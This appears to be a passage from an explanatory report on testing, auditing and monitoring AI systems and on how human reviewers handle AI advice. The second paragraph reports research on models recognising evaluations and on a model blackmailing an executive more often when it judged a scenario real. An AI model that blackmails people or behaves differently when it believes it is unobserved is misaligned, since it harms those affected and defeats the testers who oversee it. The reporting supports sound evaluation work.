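Tests of language models often measure what the model can do alone, but in practice a person decides what to ask it and what to do with the answer. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three models descriptions of ten medical situations. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. When almost 1,300 members of the public faced the same situations, those who used the models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Participants often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from several. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Newer models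 have replaced these three, but a better model does not by itself solve the problem of users giving it incomplete information.

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human judges. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models run email for an invented company that was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The researchers did not assign this belief at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the difference, but it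 does give testers reason to doubt that good behaviour in an artificial scenario will carry over to real use.

A blackmail experiment does not show that a résumé screener will treat applicants unfairly, but it suggests how employers can improve their tests. Résumés that differ only in the name are easy to recognise as a bias test, so testers should also use real applications and involve the recruiters who will work with the tool.

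### What outsiders cannot check

Regulators, journalists and customers often have to judge a model by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than this. Queries show how a model handled the cases an auditor tried, but they give weak grounds for predicting how it will handle others, and they make it hard to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the hiring tool rejected everyone from one small college. An auditor limited to queries would notice only if the test résumés included that college, while an auditor who could read the tool's rules might find the problem in minutes. The paper recommends giving auditors access to a model's internals, training data and documentation, and to the developer's own test results.

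Testing a model only by sending it questions can give misleading results. A later paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025), examined methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. A model treated this way may fail to answer a dangerous question, which suggests that the knowledge is gone. But the researchers could undo the most advanced methods within 16 steps of additional training, so the knowledge had largely remained in place. An auditor who can only send questions cannot run this test, because it requires retraining the model.

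Vendors reply that full access would endanger trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the vendor's premises, or run their tests through a restricted connection that does not let them copy the model. Amsterdam made a similar arrangement with the journalists, but did so to protect applicants' privacy. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over the model but could not legally share the data on how it had scored real people, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

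The journalists had to trust those totals, and when the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not use them to check whether Smart Check treated migrant women worse than migrant men. Anyone could read the model's 15 inputs, but finding that the bias had reversed required data on real applicants and the outcome of their investigations.

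### Audits that reassure

An organisation that pays for an audit usually hopes for a good result. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that an organisation complies with laws or norms. To judge an audit, it recommends asking who carried it out, what they examined, why, and by what standards. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, for instance, leave out age, so a clean result does not show whether a tool discriminates against older applicants.

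A company can also look good by choosing its own standard. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to get an outside assessment, but assessors may compare the company's practices only with its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against its services. Even a tough audit may change little if nobody has to act on it. In 2020, auditors hired by Facebook published a report that sharply criticised its record on civil rights, and the company promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals.

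An honest auditor can give false assurance too, by testing too few people. With 100 people per age group, the tool in the hiring example has about a 70% chance of passing despite its nine-point gap. If the vendor commissions two such tests on different applicants and publishes the better result, the chance of publishing a pass rises to 1 − 0.3², or about 91%. Requiring auditors to fix the sample size beforehand and vendors to publish every result would remove much of the vendor's advantage.

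Old assurances can also remain on the public record after evidence has contradicted them. Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check's problems, and the model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists it as "out of use". But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the advantages the city expected before the pilot. It states that the model selects applications better than a staff member can and treats almost all groups more equally than the manual process does.

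## What does monitoring reveal once a system is in use?

Amsterdam measured the results of its pilot and discovered that the bias in its corrected model had reversed. Monitoring continues this kind of measurement for as long as a system runs. When people make the decisions, a manager or auditor can ask an employee why they turned someone down. Caetano and colleagues point out that this may not work when a machine generates the rules without recording the reasons. The organisation then has to measure what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens afterwards.

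There are few agreed methods for monitoring AI systems in use. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the problem with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and distinguishes six things to monitor: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and several mentioned the cost.

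### What an employer can watch

The employer in the hiring example could track five signals.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of résumés with a career gap | The same day | The applicants or the data feed have changed | Whether the scores are still right |
| Outputs, such as selection rates | The same day, but a reliable comparison takes weeks | The tool selects one group less often than before | Whether the difference is justified |
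| Overrides by recruiters | Within days | Recruiters disagree with the tool more often than before | Who is right |
| Complaints | After weeks or months, if at all | A specific fault, perhaps one nobody had thought of | How common the fault is |
| Outcomes, such as job performance | After a year or more | Whether people with high scores do well | How rejected applicants would have done |

The fastest signals catch technical faults well. If a new application form stops sending graduation years, a daily count of empty fields will show the problem before the tool has scored many people. Complaints are much less systematic, because many applicants don't know that a tool scored them, and participants at the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy.

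### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that makes a tested model less reliable. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes, and with it the distribution of their features, P(x), but the probability of the outcome given those features, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept drift, that probability itself changes.

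Suppose a factory closes and many of its former workers apply after more than a year without a job. The points-based version of the hiring tool deducts 30 points for a long career gap, so the selection rate falls although nobody has changed the tool. This is covariate shift, and the employer can detect it from the résumés alone. Now suppose the job changes from answering phone calls to answering written messages. The résumés look the same and the tool still advances 26.4% of applicants, but the skills it rewards no longer predict good work. This is concept drift, which the employer can detect only from data on job performance.

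A change in the base rate can also make a model less useful. In the earlier benefits example, if a simpler form reduced the share of recipients who were overpaid from 5% to 2%, the share of flags that were wrong would rise from about 70% to 86%, even though the model's error rates stayed the same.

### The hiring tool month by month

The employer receives about 833 applications a month, 500 from people under 40 and 333 from people aged 40 or over. Suppose the tool originally advances 30% of both groups, and a change then lowers the older group's rate to 21%, an impact ratio of 0.70. The standard error of the monthly gap is

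√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.21 × 0.79/333),

or about 3.0 percentage points. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the gap the employer observes has to be at least 1.96 times as large, or about 5.9 points. Because the true gap is nine points, this will happen in roughly five months out of six. The employer will therefore probably notice the problem within a month.

Bad treatment of a smaller group takes longer to detect. If 42 applicants a month are aged 60 or over, and the tool treats them just as badly, the standard error of the gap between them and the under-40s is 6.6 points. The observed gap would have to reach 13 points to be detected, which would happen in about one month in four. The employer would need to combine just over four months of applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

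Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if the tool treats both groups equally, each monthly test has a 5% chance of finding a significant gap. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The employer could lower that chance to 5% by requiring stronger evidence each month, a significance level of about 0.4%. But its chance of detecting the real nine-point gap in any given month would then fall from five in six to just over one in two.

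### What the data leave out

A tool that turns away good applicants can look excellent because the employer has no performance data on the people who were rejected. One remedy is to interview a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers how the tool scored them. Suppose the employer interviews 200 of the 7,360 people rejected in a year and finds 20 of them suitable. That 10% rate suggests that the tool rejected about 736 suitable people. This estimate is much better than none, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 430 to 1,040.

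Some outcomes are known too late to be of much use for monitoring. A bank that makes five-year loans needs five years to learn how many borrowers repay in full, and by then it may have replaced the model. It can track missed payments in the first few months instead, but it would have to check whether they predict default equally well for every group.

When staff act on a warning, they may prevent the event it predicted, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a sepsis model, such as Epic's, raises 100 alerts, and 60 of the patients would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond quickly and prevent 40 of those cases, the records will show sepsis after only 20 alerts. The model will seem to have been wrong 80 times when it was wrong 40 times. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, the model could learn to rate patients who need urgent treatment as low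 risk. Recording who received treatment helps, but the hospital also needs to compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors saw no alert.

Many organisations also do not record people's race or disability, so they cannot compare error rates between groups directly. A lawsuit over facial recognition in American drugstores shows what investigators can learn without such records.

### Rite Aid

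From 2012 to 2020, the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted employees by phone when it found a match. Most entries in the database came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued the company for unfair practices.

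The FTC's (2023) complaint alleged that Rite Aid never checked the software's error rate before buying it, during a pilot or after expanding it to more stores. The first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for false identifications, and its software could not record whether a match was correct. A later system could, and company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert. But between December 2019 and July 2020 they did not do so for about two-thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid could not calculate the error rate.

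Even these incomplete records contained obvious warnings. In the same period, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. A Bronx store uploaded one photo in May 2020 that had led to more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, always "Bad Match", yet Rite Aid kept the photo in the database. A weekly list of the photos with the most alerts would have exposed the problem.

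The FTC also looked for bias without knowing customers' race or sex, using the largest ethnic group in each store's area and the first names in the database as proxies. The software gave each match a confidence score, and low-scoring matches were more likely to be wrong. Low scores were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for typically female names. This is weaker evidence than a direct count of errors, because a store's customers may differ from the people who live nearby. But Rite Aid could have made the same comparison while the system was running, and might have stopped some of the false accusations. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a photo of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair".

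Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. According to Legal Dive, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses another automated biometric system to identify security risks, it must tell the people it acts against, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. A federal court entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

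The FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to test and track the software as part of the unfair practice. It did not allege that anyone at the company intended to harm innocent customers. On the FTC's view, a company can break the law by not monitoring a system, even if the system's errors are the vendor's fault.

### Medical AI after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise many medical devices without a trial on patients if they are similar enough to devices already on the market. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices with AI functions had links to registered trials that followed patients over time. Researchers had evaluated just three by outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. So for most devices, evidence of their effects on patients has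 to come from monitoring.

Recalls are one source of such evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with recall records and found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been involved in a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised by the same route. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

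The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded manufacturers as for others. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But if more hospitals use their devices, more people could also notice a fault. A device may therefore have no recalls because it is safe or because few people check it.

The FDA's database of incident reports is even harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The reports do not include how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. A manufacturer may also have many reports because it is conscientious about filing them. None of the reports stated where the event happened. Two recorded a death, but both indicated that the device was not responsible.

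The reporting form also has no suitable category for drift or for poor performance in one group of patients, since its categories are malfunction, injury and death. A doctor may notice one missed tumour, but detecting that a device now misses 15% of tumours instead of 10% requires results from many patients, which the FDA is now trying to collect.

The FDA, which has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, asked in 2025 for public comment on how to measure their performance in real use. The patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had hired it to monitor devices in hospitals. The Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory. A public website will display the results. The project could provide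 the comparison between hospitals that the incident database lacks, but it has no results yet.

Rules for medical devices that use generative AI are at an earlier stage. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to monitor these devices after release. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

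Article 72 of the AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan and collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Deployers hold much of this data, so Article 26 requires them to keep the vendor informed. If deployers have reason to believe that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the vendor and the authorities. These duties will have practical effect once the Act's other high-risk rules apply.

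Under Article 73, vendors must report serious incidents to a national authority. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause before they have informed the authority.

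Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. But no single rejection reveals the nine-point gap, and the 15 days start only when the vendor becomes aware of the gap. Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with incident databases, which do not easily capture harm spread thinly across thousands of people. Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that existing databases depend heavily on news coverage.

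### Updates nobody announces

An employer that doesn't know its supplier has replaced the model may mistake the new model's effect for a change in the applicants. Participants at the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before staff use them.

The employer can rerun the fixed set of cases from its quality checks each week to catch unannounced updates to the tool. Suppose the set contains 200 old résumés, and the selection rate among new applicants drops from 26% to 20%. If the tool still accepts the same number of old résumés, the applicants have probably changed. If it now accepts fewer, the tool has changed. With a language model, the employer should first run the set several times to measure normal variation.

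An employer can prevent some surprises through its contract with the vendor. The contract can require the vendor to stay on one version of the model, give notice before changing it, and record which version assessed each applicant. Without that record, investigators may be unable to reproduce a disputed rejection. American medical device makers have a more formal option. They can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes and how they will test each one. If the FDA approves it, they can make those changes without a new application.

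### Who can switch it off

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on what it finds. One workshop participant told NIST it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others wanted organisations to set thresholds in advance that trigger a review or a correction. At Rite Aid, employees marked matches as wrong for months, but the company did not use their reports to remove the worst photos.

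ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide who has this authority before they buy a system. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) divides the question into three: who can override the system immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. The article also suggests drills to test the arrangement.

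A simple rule for the hiring tool could require a review after one month with a significant gap, and require the employer to stop using the tool after two in a row. If the tool treats both age groups equally, the chance of two false alarms in a row at any point in a year is below 3%. If the older group's selection rate really has fallen to 21%, the rule will stop the tool within two months about 70% of the time. Roughly 30 older applicants lose a place in the next round for each month of delay.

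The rule should name a manager who can stop the tool without asking the person who bought it. That manager also needs a way to keep hiring while the tool is off, when recruiters would have to read all 833 applications a month themselves. Without a plan for that work, the manager will be under pressure to dismiss the alarm as chance. Before switching the tool back on, the employer should find the cause, run the fixed set of résumés again and compare the selection rates on recent applications.

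## Do human reviewers catch a model's errors in experiments?

Monitoring usually reveals a problem only after it has affected many people. A human reviewer could in principle catch an error in a single case, before anyone loses a job or a benefit. Workplace records seldom show whether reviewers do this, because nobody knows what they would have decided without the system. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign the advice each reviewer sees and use cases with a known answer.

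### Why people accept bad advice

Suppose the tool in the hiring example gives a suitable older applicant a low score and a recruiter rejects her. The recruiter may have seen from the résumé that she was suitable but deferred to the tool, which is automation bias. In anchoring, the recruiter started from the low score and didn't adjust enough, which could happen just as easily with a colleague's score. In selective acceptance, the recruiter already doubted older applicants and accepted the score because it fit that view. Or the tool may have made no difference because the recruiter would have rejected her without a score.

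To separate automation bias from anchoring, researchers can give two groups the same advice and tell one group that it came from a person. To detect selective acceptance, they need to know what participants already believed or preferred. To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, they need that person's judgement from before the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies decisions by comparing people's judgements before and after advice. It associates automation bias with people who were right, received wrong advice and ended up wrong. It uses the term "self-anchoring" for the opposite failing, in which someone who was wrong rejected correct advice.

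### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran an influential early experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw a risk score made predictions that were less accurate than the score alone. The score also led them to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for White defendants.

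Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment closer to the hiring example. They analysed the choices of 528 online participants in the United States, who screened applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good work histories. The fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models.

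Participants chose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants picked two White applicants for the well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
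| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

The results offer little evidence of selective acceptance. Severe bias shifted participants' choices by about 40 percentage points whether it matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them. Participants' own beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

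The experiment cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because nobody received the same recommendations from a person. It may not show automation bias at all, because the four qualified applicants were equally good and a participant who followed the recommendations was not ignoring contrary evidence. Anyone who accepted both recommended applicants and added one more would automatically favour the group the AI favoured. The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the researchers could not see whether participants would have caught an obvious mistake. Participants picked that applicant in 15% of trials, which the researchers discarded, so some people were probably not reading closely.

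The experiment does show that adding a human reviewer does not necessarily remove a model's bias. A recruiter comparing two equally good applicants has no reason to overrule the tool's choice between them, and can make such comparisons all year without noticing that the tool nearly always favors the same group.

### Professionals who chose between applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return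 to the lender. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a model that used applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither, though it still used age. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of model they had, and warned the group whose model used gender and nationality that relying on the grades could lead them to discriminate.

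The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory model, they favoured men instead, and Italians also fared worse. The warning evidently did not stop the discriminatory model from influencing them, although they had some reason to follow that model, since it was the more accurate of the two and they were paid by results.

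The influence was still quite weak. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. In the Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both are accurate, and a model can change which group comes out ahead even if people reject much of its advice.

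Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred, so they could look for selective acceptance. They write that professionals followed the discriminatory model more often when its advice matched their preferences. But those preferences affected choices about equally with either model and with no model. If the effects of preferences and advice add together, people will agree with a model more often when its advice matches their preferences, even if they don't treat that advice any differently. The evidence for selective acceptance is therefore weak. The study had no human adviser, so it also cannot separate automation bias from anchoring.

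### The same wrong answer from a person or a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) makes that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

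A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points away from the fair one. In the harsh version, teachers ended up 1.4 points away on average if they thought a colleague had given the mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for teachers' backgrounds and locations, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. In the lenient version, teachers were almost two points away with either label, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance.

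The exercise and the mark were identical, so this experiment isolates the effect of the AI label. That effect was about a tenth of the original three-point error, and it appeared only when the mark was too low. Much of the remaining error may have come from anchoring, but the researchers could not measure this because they had no group that marked the exercise without seeing the 5. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for not giving the "fair" mark.

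The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they give employers no reason to assume that people who are comfortable with technology are better reviewers. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent the AI seemed to the teachers. They asked about this only after the marking, so some teachers may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

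*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) also compared advice from people and machines. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, along with a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two kinds of prediction never differed by more than two points. One group had to accept the prediction, while the other could change it.

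People who could change the predictions made them slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points against 17.4. They changed 60% of the predictions with large errors and 64% of the others, and the changes they made to the badly wrong predictions were smaller, at 9.6 points against 11.3. The same happened when the advice came from a human. Participants were equally likely to change human and model predictions, and they moved the human ones by only about 0.9 points more, so automation bias was a small part of the problem.

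Participants had the same nine facts as the model, which explains the result more simply than the idea that reviewers are drawn to bad advice. If a pupil with a typical profile had an unusually good day, participants could not have told from those facts that the prediction was badly wrong. A human check can help only if the reviewer has information the model lacks or makes better use of the same facts.

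People can also miss a model's errors when they have all the information they need to catch them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and some saw suggestions from a model that consistently got one type of image wrong. Those participants made more errors on that type than participants who saw no suggestions, and almost none on the other images.

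A test that measures only overall accuracy might miss such an influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations made people more willing to say yes, and their threshold for doing so kept shifting as they saw more recommendations, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A recruiter who wrongly advances ten more applicants and wrongly rejects ten fewer makes as many mistakes as before, but different people benefit.

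### When a person and a model beat both alone

Even a reviewer who misses many errors might improve the final decisions. Suppose the hiring tool and a recruiter separately assess 1,000 applications. Both are right about 600, only the tool is right about 200, only the recruiter is right about 100, and both are wrong about the last 100. The tool alone makes 800 correct decisions and the recruiter alone makes 700. The recruiter then sees the tool's recommendations and has the final say. If the recruiter keeps every decision on which the two agree, the number of correct final decisions depends on how the recruiter resolves the 300 disagreements.

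| What the recruiter does | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides in a random 40% of disagreements | 40 | 80 | 760 |
| Often recognises the tool's errors | 60 | 20 | 840 |
| Always overrides | 100 | 200 | 700 |

This follows from a simple formula, which can be derived from Campagner and colleagues' framework:

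accuracy together − accuracy of the tool = share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides.

The second recruiter does better than a recruiter without the tool, but worse than the tool alone. This is the usual result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

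The average combines two very different results. The combination of people and AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but it beat both when people were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the model was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model's advice.

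*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Newer evidence doesn't support reading this as progress. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Another limitation is that AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the authors checking 30 papers at each stage.

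Better models will make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because a reviewer checking a tool that is rarely wrong has few chances to correct it and many to introduce errors. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this in seven medical case studies, where a strong advantage for the AI could discourage people from correcting it.

These averages don't settle whether a human should review a hiring tool. They count every error equally, while discriminatory errors may matter more under the law. They also measure success by the outcome the researchers chose. If doctors had overruled the American health programme's model for patients who were very ill but whose care cost little, they would have looked less accurate at predicting costs but helped those patients more.

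### Do explanations help?

In theory, an explanation helps a reviewer spot bad advice, because bad advice should come with bad reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance 48 real proposals submitted to an innovation competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

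Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding the AI's rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. Evaluators seem to have treated a persuasive, consistent story as evidence that the advice was right.

The 2025 paper reported that both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a 2026 version found that only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that when the AI recommended rejection, the rationales led evaluators to turn down substantially more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. The study judged decisions against that panel's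 views, and experts can be wrong about which early ideas will succeed.

This experiment and the one with Greek teachers both suggest that people are especially reluctant to correct a machine that is too harsh. Two studies of such different tasks can't establish a general rule. But the hiring tool rejects 7,360 of 10,000 applicants, so even a slight reluctance to overrule it would affect many people.

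Other evidence is more favorable to explanations. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in studies where it explained its output. In 2024, they had found no significant effect of explanations. But the new result comes from comparing different studies, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or better models. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance, and one in which explanations were more valuable for difficult tasks.

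The type of explanation probably matters a great deal. Reviewers can easily check the claim that an applicant has no forklift licence against her résumé, but it is harder to check the claim that she "lacks strategic vision", which may sound equally convincing. The evaluators in the innovation experiment mostly had to judge claims that were hard to check, since nobody can look up whether an early idea will work. Chen and colleagues also found that language models' written reasons may omit what influenced their answers.

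A model's confidence may help a reviewer more than its reasons do, provided that the model tends to be more confident when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was again the AUC, here the probability that an adviser was more confident about a random correct answer than about a random wrong one. For each 0.1 increase in AUC, the accuracy of the person and the AI together rose by about two percentage points relative to the better of the two alone.

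A working paper by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School found that people often avoid extra information because it could complicate a decision or make them morally uncomfortable, Recruiting News Network reports. An employer that adds an "explain" button to show a model's reasons should therefore check how often recruiters press it.

### Would accountable professionals do better?

Someone paid a few dollars to judge invented applicants has little reason to work hard at it, whereas a real recruiter has training, a reputation and perhaps a manager who will ask questions. This objection applies most to the experiments by Green and Chen and by Wilson and colleagues, who recruited participants online. The 2026 meta-analysis gives it some support, since online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

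However, professionals did not do clearly better in the experiments that recruited them. The Greek teachers corrected only part of a visible error, and the Italian and German professionals discriminated in whichever direction their model's recommendations did. Wilson and colleagues' participants with hiring experience were no more resistant to biased advice than those without it. Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts could even do worse than the students they tested on some tasks, because experts tend to give good advice too little weight.

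Accountability changes how people use AI, sometimes for the worse. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they had used the AI. They followed its recommendations less often and got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on their answers. They may have worried about seeming lazy or dependent. An employer that asks recruiters to justify each override could create the opposite pressure, because recruiters would have less to explain when they agreed with the tool.

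Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Even conscientious reviewers like these may accept a discriminatory recommendation if they believe the company wants it.

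The artificial tasks could make reviewers look better or worse than they are at work. Each Greek teacher checked one exercise, with the correct answers listed, and the suggested mark was always wrong. Someone who reviews hundreds of mostly correct recommendations a week might soon stop looking closely. But the experiments leave out much of what a good reviewer knows. In their comments, the teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. If the fair mark depends only on the number of correct answers, any allowance for her would count as an error.

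## When does human oversight work in practice?

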